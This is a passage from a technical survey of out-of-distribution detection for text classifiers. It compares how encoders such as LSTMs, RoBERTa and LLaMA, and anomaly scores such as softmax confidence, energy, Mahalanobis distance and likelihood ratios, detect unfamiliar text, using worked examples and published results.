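Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 94% to 95% on product reviews and critics' short snippets with an averaging classifier trained on long IMDB reviews. Text length doesn't explain this result, because random variation makes an averaging classifier more confident on shorter texts, and here the familiar texts were the longer ones. With 231-word reviews and snippets of about 20 words, the formula for averages predicts an AUROC of about 18%.

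The formula fails because it assumes that words have equally large scores in familiar and unfamiliar texts. This classifier's mean confidence was 62% on the product reviews and 63% on the snippets, compared with 74% on the IMDB reviews that it labelled wrongly. Most words in the unfamiliar texts evidently had small scores, or scores that cancelled out, and this affected confidence more than length did.

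The researchers describe the familiar group behind these figures in one place as only the correctly classified test reviews, and in another as all the test reviews. Leaving out the misclassified reviews would raise the AUROCs, since those reviews tend to have low confidence. The classifier mislabelled 11.9% of IMDB reviews. Even if its confidence scores had separated those from the unfamiliar texts no better than chance, including them would have lowered the AUROCs only to about 89%.

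The GRU results are also hard to explain by length. The SST network's AUROC was low on the long texts of IMDB and Yelp, but it was only about four points higher on Multi30K's short captions. On SNLI, whose texts in that experiment were also short single sentences, it was 17 points higher than on the captions, and length can't explain a gap that large between two sets of short texts.

The network trained on TREC gives clearer evidence that text much longer than the training data doesn't always raise confidence. TREC consists of individual questions, so a full IMDB review is far longer than anything the network was trained on, yet its AUROC on IMDB was 78%, well above the 50% expected by chance. The network trained on newsgroup posts did about equally well on long reviews (79.9%) and short captions (78.3%).

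Text length may still explain the bag-of-words classifier's overconfidence, because none of this evidence tests a model that sums word counts. Recurrent networks have bounded outputs, and the IMDB classifier averaged instead of summing. The evidence does rule out a general law that classifiers trained on short texts are overconfident on long ones. It also suggests that the averaging classifiers and the word2vec LSTM failed for other reasons. There is no good explanation yet for the word2vec LSTM's AUROC of 36% on RTE. It may have been an unlucky training run, since the LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 54% on the same texts.

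### Do supervised classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues would consider the search for particular causes somewhat beside the point. Their paper *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) extends their objection from the MSP to all detectors that use a classifier's uncertainty or its features.

Feature-based methods measure how far an input's vector is from those of the training data, but the paper argues that distance is not the same as unfamiliarity. It also argues that larger models, more training data, combinations of the two families of methods, and better estimates of a model's own uncertainty don't help, because none of them changes the question the classifier learned to answer. It makes the same criticism of Outlier Exposure.

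The argument fits the sentiment classifiers well. Training on film reviews rewards a network for separating praise from complaint, but the training objective doesn't push its confidence on newsgroup posts up or down. That confidence therefore depends on the vocabulary, the text lengths and the encoder.

The argument is so general that it can't explain why some classifiers detect unfamiliar text much better than others. It applies equally to the bag of words, which had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts, and to RoBERTa, which had an AUROC of 90% on the same posts with the same training task and detection score. It also applies to the GRU trained on TREC, which had an AUROC of at least 75% on all ten of its out-of-distribution sources. Even if a classifier's confidence doesn't directly measure whether text is familiar, the two are closely correlated in some classifiers, and a developer needs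 to know which ones and why.

The claim about Outlier Exposure is also harder to accept in practice than in principle, because the method raised the film-review GRU's mean AUROC from 62% to about 90%. Li, Lu and colleagues could fairly reply that an average over ten chosen sources doesn't guarantee the same result on an eleventh. They are right that confidence comes with no guarantee of detecting unfamiliar text. That would explain unreliable detection, but not why the bag-of-words classifier was consistently wrong about newsgroup posts. Explaining that requires looking at the particular classifier.

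### Experiments that would separate the causes

Most of the explanations imply different effects from simple changes to the texts, and the classifiers are small enough to retrain on an ordinary computer. The table gives the predicted effects for the two calculations above. The summing classifier starts from an AUROC of 16% on 300-word posts, and the averaging classifier with a shifted mean starts from 18%. Both calculations assume a linear classifier with no constant term, and reviews with random weights.

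| Change | Summed weights | Averaged vectors with a shifted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each post to 19 words | AUROC rises to 50% | AUROC rises only to 28% |
| Repeat each film review four times | AUROC rises to 50% | no change |
| Pad each film review to 300 words with words of zero weight | no change | AUROC falls to nearly 0% |
| Count the labels given to the posts | about half "positive" | nearly all the same |

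When truncating newsgroup posts, random 19-word windows from the body are better than the first 19 words, which may be mostly header. If the padding is a function word such as "of", it may have a small nonzero weight, and a few hundred copies would add up in a sum. With a linear bag of words, a researcher can read the weights directly and pad with neutral words, or with several words whose weights cancel.

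Plotting the size of the logit gap against text length would show the effect without altering any text. The logit gap is better for this than confidence, which flattens out near 1. Each source needs its own plot, because differences between sources would otherwise look like effects of length. On logarithmic axes, a classifier that sums over words gives a slope of ½ if the words' contributions vary randomly around zero, and a slope of 1 if they consistently favor one class. For a classifier that averages over words, random variation gives a slope of −½, and a consistent preference for one class gives a line that levels off.

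A researcher could test whether unknown words raise confidence by running the same posts through the same classifier three times, with the unknown words dropped, replaced by the shared marker, and replaced by known words of neutral weight. The researcher could also replace words in film reviews with the marker, in the same proportion as in the posts, and see whether confidence rises. Retraining the classifier from several random starting points would help distinguish two possible causes. If the marker's untrained weight is responsible, some of the retrained classifiers should call nearly all the posts "positive" and others nearly all "negative". If the vocabulary itself leans toward one label, the retrained classifiers should all favor that label.

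Testing the effect of having two labels requires changing the training labels rather than the test texts. One could train a GRU on 20 Newsgroups twice, first with the usual 20 labels and then with the groups merged into two arbitrary sets of ten. The training texts, and therefore their lengths and vocabulary, would be the same both times. If the AUROC on captions and film reviews fell from around 80% toward the 60% typical of the film-review classifier, that would show that having fewer labels worsens detection, and that the subject of the training task matters less than it now appears to.

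## Choosing the text encoder: what pretraining adds

Word counts and averages may explain why some older classifiers failed, but they don't explain why the Transformers succeeded on the same film reviews with the same detection score. BERT differs from an LSTM in architecture, size, pretraining text and how much of the network was pretrained. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed four possible reasons why the Transformers were more robust, meaning better at both labelling unfamiliar text and detecting it. They ran no experiment to separate the four.

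### Accuracy, data and self-supervision

The Transformers were more accurate on film reviews, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flawed explanation, because higher accuracy had not reliably made earlier models more robust. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) gives a stronger reason to reject it. The researchers used RoBERTa as released, without training it on newsgroup posts. Its accuracy on the posts was 5.3%, about what guessing gives with 20 labels, yet the distances between its vectors separated the posts from image captions perfectly. This shows that an encoder can support detection without supporting accurate labels, but because the score was distance, it doesn't settle how accuracy affects confidence.

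Diverse pretraining data is a more promising explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues call it partial and cite work on images, where more varied training data improved both generalization and detection. The evidence from text is mixed. RoBERTa learned from more text than BERT, and more varied text, but in 2020 its mean AUROC was only 0.3 points above BERT Large's. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two without fine-tuning, at similar sizes, on changes of style or domain. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar texts, BERT also accepted 61% of the OOD texts and RoBERTa 30%. A larger RoBERTa accepted 59%, so the increase in size hurt detection about as much as the change in pretraining text had helped.

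The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that BERT was a better detector than GloVe, even though BERT learned from only about 3 billion tokens and GloVe from about 840 billion. But these counts aren't directly comparable, because GloVe's tokens trained only fixed word vectors, while BERT's also trained the layers that combine them. More text may still help when it trains the whole encoder.

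The last candidate is self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues again rely on image research, where this kind of training greatly improved detection. But word2vec also learns by predicting words from unlabelled text, so self-supervision alone doesn't distinguish BERT from the older classifiers. BERT differs because its entire encoder was trained this way, not only its word vectors. A clean test, which the 2020 comparison didn't include, would pretrain an LSTM encoder on BERT's text and then train it on film reviews.

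### What an encoder keeps and what fine-tuning removes

To guess the missing word in "the ___ needs a new gasket", a network has to work out from the other words that the subject is engines. Other blanks depend on whether the writer is chatty or formal. Pretraining on a huge number of blanks therefore trains the network to record topic and style in its vectors. Film-review labels train an LSTM to record only praise and complaint, so its vectors capture anything else by accident.

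Fine-tuning also trains a pretrained network to keep only what helps it predict the labels. Suppose each text's vector has two entries, one for sentiment and one for genre. Short expert praise is at (1, 0) and long amateur praise is at (1, 5), so they are easy to tell apart. The genre entry doesn't help the network classify the sentiment of expert reviews. If fine-tuning on those reviews shrinks it fifty-fold, the amateur praise moves to (1, 0.1), very close to the expert praise. The classifier is as accurate as before, but a detector that uses the new vectors has lost most of the difference that best distinguished the amateur reviews.

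Chen and colleagues looked for this loss in RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on SST-2. At intervals, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from its vectors how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, neither of which has much to do with sentiment. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on film reviews tended to rise, while both probes and the AUROC against IMDB reviews tended to get worse.

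Those trends might only coincide, so the team also tried three ways of fine-tuning that disturb the pretrained network less. The most effective was to train the new output layer alone before training everything. When the style or domain changed, this cut the share of OOD texts that went undetected from 81% to 60%. That disturbing the network less reduced the failure comes close to demonstrating that fine-tuning erases useful features. The fix was only partial, though, since the network without fine-tuning missed only 30%.

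Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the unfamiliar texts belong to a withheld class. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) examined RoBERTa's vectors after fine-tuning on the 150 intents of CLINC150. The requests for each intent formed a tight cluster, and the cluster centres were nearly at right angles to one another. Familiar requests therefore occupied roughly 150 directions of a much larger space, while out-of-scope requests also extended into the others. The researchers did not find this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in a ConvNet trained on the same requests.

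### Frozen encoders against fine-tuned ones

A frozen encoder is a pretrained network used without further training. It doesn't produce a useful confidence score, so the detector measures how far a text's vector is from those of the training texts. Uppaal and colleagues say they were the first to do this with an unmodified language model, though Chen and colleagues credit the method to *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021).

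Chen and colleagues tested four background shifts and four semantic shifts. The background shifts were between SST-2 and IMDB, and between a Twitter and a Wikipedia collection of toxic and harmless comments, each in both directions. The semantic shifts were within news and dialogue datasets. The table gives average percentages for RoBERTa Base over five runs. FPR95_ID is the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar texts.

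| Encoder and score | Background shift, AUROC | Background shift, FPR95_ID | Semantic shift, AUROC | Semantic shift, FPR95_ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, confidence | 65.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuned, distance | 72.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 33.9 |
| Frozen, distance | 93.3 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 |

The frozen encoder is much better at detecting background shift and much worse at detecting semantic shift. Uppaal and colleagues found the same reversal with RoBERTa Base. The next table gives AUROC followed by FPR95_ID for four of their nine pairs, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the training vectors.

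| Familiar text | OOD text | Frozen | Fine-tuned for 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100 / 0 | 94.5 / 28.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 99.0 / 1.2 | 96.1 / 20.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 89.3 / 61.8 |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 55.0 / 93.9 | 87.7 / 46.7 |

The frozen encoder performed close to chance on the news classes. Its vectors for all the news stories formed one cluster, with the withheld classes mixed in among the rest. Measuring the distance to a nearby training text instead of to the class centres raised the AUROC to 81.6%, still 11 points below the fine-tuned encoder scored the same way.

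Length may account for part of the near-perfect results. IMDB reviews are far longer than SST-2 reviews, and Chen and colleagues' probes recovered length more easily before fine-tuning. Their frozen detector let through 0.01% of IMDB reviews when SST-2 was familiar, but 44% and 74% of the OOD texts in the two tests on toxic comments. The table's average of 29.9% hides this difference. Uppaal and colleagues tested newsgroup posts against seven other sources, and the frozen encoder had an FPR95_ID of zero on all of them except IMDB, the source of long reviews. Neither team matched text lengths. A length-matched evaluation would show how much of the frozen encoder's advantage comes from style and subject.

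A frozen encoder also makes a poor classifier. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only an output layer on top of it, accuracy reached 61% after 100 passes through the training data, compared with 86% after ten passes when they trained the whole network. Stopping training early is a possible compromise. One version of the newsgroup classifier had an AUROC of 95.5% against RTE after a single pass and 91.9% after ten.

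The other compromise is to run both encoders. GNOME, a method from Chen and colleagues, computes a distance with each, rescales the two distances to be comparable on familiar text, and averages them. Its FPR95_ID was 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift. The better single encoder for each kind of shift does somewhat better, but an operator has to know which shift to expect to choose it.

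They also nearly repeated the 2020 test, with SST-2 as the familiar text and TREC questions in place of newsgroup posts. FPR95_ID averaged 70.0% for the fine-tuned classifier's confidence, 48.8% for distance in the same network, 35.8% for distance in the frozen network and 26.0% for GNOME. The 2020 results therefore understate how well a pretrained Transformer can distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text, because most of the information that separates them never reaches the two logits.

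### Do later comparisons reproduce the 2020 ranking?

Podolskiy and colleagues provide the closest check on what pretraining adds. They compared RoBERTa with older classifiers, an LSTM and a ConvNet that used GloVe vectors, on the same task and with the same score, the MSP. The texts were requests to dialogue systems, and each AUROC is an average of ten runs.

| Training data | Bag of words | LSTM | ConvNet | RoBERTa |
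|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 150 labels | 91.5 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| ROSTD, 12 labels | 94.2 | 73.7 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| ROSTD, merged into 3 labels | 98.0 | 86.3 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| SNIPS, some of 7 labels | 92.4 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

RoBERTa comes first in every row, as the Transformers did in 2020, but the order below it changes. The bag of words, which produced the worst failures on newsgroup posts, beats the LSTM everywhere and the ConvNet once. No average is near chance, and the ConvNet trails RoBERTa by at most four points. The Transformers therefore keep their lead, but the older models do not collapse on short requests sorted by intent. This fits the suspicion that long posts and sentiment labels were a large part of the reason they collapsed before.

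The two ROSTD rows also help test whether having few labels makes detection hard, because they use the same requests and differ only in their labels. Cutting 12 labels to three raised the AUROC of all three older classifiers and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged. The comparison did not go down to two labels, and the merged labels remained meaningful because they followed the dataset's own hierarchy. Even so, the result is evidence against the number of labels being a main cause of the failures, which makes the subject of the training task a more likely cause.

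The LSTM's AUROC on the 12-label version had a standard deviation of 8.3 points across runs, compared with 1.2 for the ConvNet and 0.2 for RoBERTa. Variation as large as the LSTM's could explain its 44% on newsgroup posts in 2020.

Xiao and Fan (2025) removed classifier training from the comparison in *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark they revised in August 2026. They froze every encoder, turned each text into a vector, and passed the vectors to the same ten anomaly detectors. Most of their twelve tests treat some classes of a dataset as normal and others as anomalous. The averages below cover all ten detectors and all twelve tests, for encoders that represent a text by the mean of its token vectors.

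| Frozen encoder | Mean AUROC | Tests on which it beats GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 66.1 | – |
| BERT Large | 67.7 | 6 of 12 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, adapted to see words on both sides | 62.7 | 4 of 12 |
| The same, after supervised contrastive training | 78.0 | 12 of 12 |

Averaged GloVe vectors did about as well as BERT, so the 2020 results don't show that a pretrained Transformer's vectors are always better for detection, however they are used. On withheld classes, BERT's advantage seems to depend heavily on fine-tuning, which reorganizes its vectors around the known classes. It is still unclear whether a Transformer's vectors are better than GloVe's for detecting text from a different source, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Uppaal and colleagues compared their frozen networks with averaged GloVe vectors. If GloVe also separated newsgroup posts from captions perfectly, the frozen Transformer's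 perfect score would be less impressive.

### Noisy labels are a different problem

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, appear to contradict the 2020 paper. They flipped some of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDB, trained ten of the same kinds of classifier on the result, and concluded that Transformers are less robust to noisy data than several older models.

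Mishra and colleagues' experiment measures accuracy on reviews. It includes no OOD text and no anomaly score, so it is not evidence about detection. The accuracy results also need careful interpretation. With 30% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7% and the word2vec LSTM's from 86.3% to 82.9%. The LSTM lost less, but RoBERTa was still more accurate. The paper's robustness measure divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy, so a classifier scores well if its accuracy barely changes, even if that accuracy was low to begin with. The experiment does show that "robustness" covers several properties, and a developer with badly labelled training data should test separately for robustness to label noise.

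### Large decoder models as encoders

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published up to May 2025, counts BERT as a large language model along with decoders such as GPT, but the difference between BERT and decoders matters for detection. A decoder learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text, and researchers often use that vector to represent the text.

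Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested four LLaMA decoders with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Using distances between the frozen models' vectors to detect text from other datasets gave an AUROC of at least 99% at every size, whether the familiar text was SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups. Frozen RoBERTa, with 110 million parameters, had already scored about as well on newsgroup posts, so scale adds little there.

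Size mattered more when the researchers withheld half the intents in CLINC150's banking or travel domain. These AUROCs are for frozen models.

| Model | Cosine distance, banking | Cosine distance, travel | Confidence, banking | Confidence, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 89.1 | 88.7 | 72.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 90.3 | 92.2 | 73.9 | 63.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | 91.0 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |

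Liu and colleagues estimated the confidence of a model with no classification layer by comparing the probabilities of the first token of each label's name. This worked badly on newsgroups, where the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 44.1%. A pretrained Transformer can also do worse than chance if nobody has trained it to choose among the labels.

The researchers attribute the success of cosine distance to how decoders arrange their vectors. BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between any two texts is small, while LLaMA's are spread more evenly. This difference may well explain why angles alone are enough for LLaMA. It doesn't show that decoders hold more information about unfamiliar text, since Mahalanobis distance came within about two points of cosine distance in every test with a frozen model.

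Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to write out the name of the correct label, instead of adding a classification layer. They report that, compared with a classification layer, this considerably improved detection of withheld intents and kept detection more stable as accuracy rose. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) takes a related approach with Llama and Mistral models, but scores texts by their likelihood instead of distance.

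Xiao and Fan's results show that size alone is a poor guide to choosing an encoder. LLaMA-2 outperformed GloVe only after contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Encoders based on large language models had the two best results on every test. But no encoder helped much when the normal texts were positive IMDB reviews and the anomalies were negative ones, and the highest AUROC on that test was 56.5%. Vectors that separate subjects well may be nearly useless for detecting a new opinion about the same subject.

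### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

OOD text comes from outside the training distribution, but *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, notes that these models' training data is often inaccessible or too large to explore. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that with such a corpus, it is hard to specify what the model has not seen. LLaMA's training data, for example, surely included posts about motorcycles.

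Uppaal and colleagues resolve this difficulty for text classifiers by defining familiar text by the task's dataset, regardless of what the encoder saw in pretraining. The motorcycle post is therefore OOD for a film-review classifier even if LLaMA has processed many similar posts. A general assistant has no such dataset. Lang and colleagues describe OOD inputs to generative models as ones that differ greatly from the training data, and add that errors may build up as the model produces each token. But an operator who can't examine the training data can't apply that test, and would do better to write down which requests the assistant is meant to handle.

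Pretraining still makes OOD detection harder to measure. 20 Newsgroups dates from 1995 and IMDB's review collection from 2011, and both are public, so a recent model may have trained on both the familiar and the OOD texts. Its vectors might then separate these collections better than they would separate kinds of text absent from its training data. If so, public benchmarks would overstate how well the detector works in use. This is a conjecture, and nobody outside the developer can check it when the training corpus is unpublished. Testing with private requests, or with texts written after the model's training ended, avoids the problem.

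### Frozen, fine-tuned or large

A fine-tuned encoder of BERT's size is the best starting point when the likely problem is unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. The operator needs it anyway to label requests accurately. On CLINC150, fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 97.1% using confidence scores and 98.4% using distance scores. Fine-tuned encoders do worse at detecting text that has valid labels but a new style or source. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors missed more than 80% of the OOD texts of this kind.

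If text from elsewhere is the main worry, an operator should use a frozen copy of the encoder for detection and the fine-tuned one for labelling, which takes a second pass through a small network for each text. The published evidence for this is strong, but the operator should first check whether a rule based only on length would do as well. An operator who expects both kinds of shift, or doesn't know which to expect, should combine the two distances and also try averaging the vectors from RoBERTa's first and last layers in the frozen copy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this averaging lowered the frozen detector's FPR95_ID on withheld classes from 70.7% to 47.5%, but raised it on background shift from 29.9% to 36.0%.

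A large language model is worth the cost mainly when there are too few labelled examples for fine-tuning and the unfamiliar requests are close to the supported ones. LLaMA-65B did well in that setting without fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues needed four data-centre GPUs to run it. A 7-billion-parameter model with contrastive training is a cheaper candidate. These models are old by 2026 standards, and a newer one may do better, but it should still beat the frozen copy of RoBERTa on the operator's own texts before the operator adopts it.

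## Choosing the anomaly score

Detectors with the same encoder can give very different results depending on the anomaly score. Baran and colleagues compared eight scores on the same fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. For classifiers trained on Yelp reviews and tested on IMDB film reviews, the AUROC was 26.8% with the worst score and 88.6% with the best. A pretrained Transformer can therefore also do much worse than chance if the score is badly chosen.

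Most scores use the classifier's outputs, the distance between a text's vector and those of the training texts, or the probability that a language model gives the text. Outlier Exposure instead trains the classifier further on sample outliers so that an ordinary output score works better.

### Output scores: MSP and energy

The MSP uses the probabilities that come out of softmax. The energy score uses the logits that go in:

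energy anomaly score = −T × log [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

T, the temperature, is an adjustable constant set to 1 in these examples. In this table, the second pair of logits is the first pair with 10 added to each.

| Logits | Confidence | MSP anomaly score | Energy anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.82 | −0.82 | −2.20 |
| 12.0 and 10.5 | 0.82 | −0.82 | −12.20 |

If two texts get the same logits except that the second text's are all 10 higher, their softmax confidence is the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores differ by 10, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the sum of exponentials by exp(10), and the energy formula takes the logarithm of that sum. By energy, the second text therefore looks much more familiar than the first.

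With T = 1, the energy anomaly score is the log of the confidence, minus the largest logit. With K labels, the log confidence lies between −log K and 0, a range of only 0.69 for two labels, so the score mostly depends on the largest logit.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the overall size of a text's logits is informative. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it. With two labels, each training step also changes the two sets of output weights by equal and opposite amounts. If those weights start small, the two logits stay nearly opposite, such as 2.3 and −2.3. Confidence and energy then both depend almost entirely on the gap between the logits, and they rank texts in nearly the same order. With more labels, two texts can have the same confidence but quite different energies, even if their logits always add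 up to zero.

The results fit this reasoning. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the scores on fine-tuned RoBERTa. Energy had a slightly lower mean AUROC than the MSP for the two sentiment classifiers (87.5% against 88.1% for SST-2, and 95.8% against 96.4% for IMDB). It did better for question types (95.5% against 94.3%) and newsgroups (90.4% against 88.0%).

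Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, compared the scores over 1,440 combinations of training set, test set, encoder, random seed and stage of fine-tuning. The mean AUROC was 89.9% for energy and 89.7% for the MSP. Half of their training sets had only two labels, which may be why the average difference is so small.

Both scores need only the classifier's logits, so they take little extra computation. Their main weakness is background shift. When Baran and colleagues trained on one kind of review and tested on another, energy did no better than the MSP on average.

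### Distance scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's vector is from the nearest class, relative to how widely the training texts are spread. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the assumption behind it, which is that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of vectors and that all the clouds share one covariance. The calculation has three steps:

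1. Average the vectors of the training texts in each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training vector h_i the mean of its own class, and compute one shared covariance matrix from the N differences: Σ = (1/N) × sum of (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ.
3. For a new text with vector h, compute (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class. The smallest result is the anomaly score.

Suppose a film-review classifier gives each text a vector with two entries, one for sentiment and one for something unrelated, such as genre. Four positive training reviews are at (1, ±0.5) and (3, ±0.5), and four negative ones are at (−1, ±0.5) and (−3, ±0.5). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Within each class, the two entries are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean is therefore a² + 4b², where a and b are the differences from that mean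 in the first and second entries.

If the logit gap equals the first entry, three new texts get these scores:

| Text | Vector | Confidence | Distance² to positive mean | Distance² to negative mean | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical praise | (2, 0.5) | 0.88 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Lukewarm review | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Newsgroup post | (2, 2) | 0.88 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

The post and the lukewarm review are both 2 units from the positive mean in ordinary distance, but the post gets a much higher anomaly score because training reviews vary little in the direction where it differs from them. The classifier's confidence is the same for the post as for typical praise, so the MSP would flag the lukewarm review first.

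This score needs the training texts and their labels, access to the encoder's vectors, and enough texts to estimate the covariance. RoBERTa Base produces vectors with 768 entries, but 50 training texts in ten classes vary in at most 40 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. An operator with so little data would have to adjust the matrix or use a simpler distance.

The Mahalanobis distance usually detects out-of-distribution text better than output scores do. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings* reports a mean AUROC over four training sets of 96.7% for the distance and 91.7% for the MSP. Colombo and colleagues found a similar advantage, with 93.8% compared to 89.7%. But because the distance normally uses the last layer of a fine-tuned network, it can miss differences that fine-tuning has removed. In one test, RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 had an AUROC of only 69.9% with IMDB reviews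 as the out-of-distribution data.

#### Averaging tokens and layers

A Transformer computes a vector for every token in every layer. The usual practice is to keep only one, the last layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text, because the classification layer uses it. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes averaging them all. If h_ij is the vector of token j in layer i, for a text of n tokens and a network of L layers,

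v = (1/L) × sum over layers i of [(1/n) × sum over tokens j of h_ij]

The detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance from v as before. In an exploratory test with SST-2 as the familiar text and 20 Newsgroups as the unfamiliar text, the choice of vector had these effects:

| Vector given to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Opening marker, last layer | 90.5 |
| All tokens, last layer | 93.2 |
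| Opening marker, all layers | 94.3 |
| All tokens, first and last layers | 98.7 |
| All tokens, all layers | 99.99 |

Over the paper's four training sets, averaging tokens and layers raised the mean AUROC from 96.7% to 99.3%. It requires no retraining.

The gain depends on the kind of shift. With SST-2 as the familiar text, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% against IMDB and from 75.5% to 82.3% against a set of customer reviews. AUROC rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% against withheld news classes, and from 97.6% to 97.9% against CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

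Length probably explains some of the IMDB result, as it may for frozen encoders. A probe for sentence length was 48.6% accurate with the fine-tuned network's usual vector and 91.3% with the averaged one.

Colombo and colleagues got the opposite result when they averaged layers. The mean AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 93.8% with the last layer to 81.2% with the average of all layers. They suggest that averaged vectors may not follow the Gaussian distributions that the method assumes. It is unclear why the two papers disagree. Averaging also hurt RoBERTa in Colombo and colleagues' tests. They measured the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one, but found that this made little difference.

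Their own score avoids the Gaussian assumption. They project the new text and the training texts of its predicted class onto a random direction, then find the share of training texts on each side of the new text. The smaller share is close to one half for a text in the middle and zero for a text beyond all the others. Averaging this share over many directions measures how central the text is. Combined with layer averaging, the score had a mean AUROC of 97.0%. Its largest improvement over last-layer Mahalanobis distance was on SST-2 (86.3% to 93.8%), but Mahalanobis distance did better on question types (99.0% against 97.6%).

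#### Attention pooling

Averaging token vectors can also erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

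The method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A learned direction w gives each token vector z a raw score, w · z, and softmax turns the raw scores into weights. If w is (1, 1), the tokens of a familiar text score 2 and −2 and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average of their scores is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text score 0, so its weighted average is 0, which makes familiar and unfamiliar texts easy to tell apart.

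The full anomaly score compares each text with the whole training set along M learned directions:

d² = sum over j of [w_j · pool(text, w_j) − w_j · pool(training set, w_j)]²

Here "pool" is the weighted average of the token vectors. Training chooses directions that make d² small for familiar texts, with a penalty that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. A constant β multiplies the raw scores before softmax. If β is zero, all the weights are equal. If there are also as many directions as entries in each vector, the formula reduces to a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean. The method therefore generalizes the older one, and it needs no class labels.

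### Likelihood scores

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The average negative log-likelihood of a text of n tokens is

s = −(1/n) × sum over t of log p(token t | earlier tokens)

The score is in bits per token if the logarithms are base 2. For example, if a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for an average of 2. The model must be trained or fine-tuned on familiar text, but the text doesn't need labels. Arora and colleagues found that this kind of score detected most background shifts better than a classifier's confidence did.

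A likelihood score can fail because some text is easy to predict whatever its source. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a character-level language model on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, then tested it on 150-character sequences from the English Web Treebank's answers, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and blogs. The mean AUROC was 77.5%, but the mean FPR90, the share of newspaper sequences wrongly flagged when 90% of web sequences are detected, was 99.0%, worse than the 90% expected by chance. Typically, about a tenth of the web sequences were more predictable to the model than 99% of the newspaper sequences.

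The researchers don't identify those sequences, but some may be repeated characters or stock phrases, which a character-level model can easily continue. A word-level model did better, with an AUROC of 81.2% and an FPR90 of 48.5%.

The problem also occurs with images. A density model trained on photographs of objects such as cars and trucks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, for an AUROC of 15.8%. Hofmann and colleagues found an AUROC below chance when they scored a news summarizer by how predictable its own output was. The summarizer was trained on BBC articles, and its AUROC against CNN and Daily Mail articles was 41.7%. They mention that such summarizers often respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", which would be easy for the model to predict and could explain the low AUROC.

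The likelihood ratio corrects for text that is easy or hard in general by using a second language model trained on broad text:

r = (1/n) × [log p_general(text) − log p_familiar(text)]

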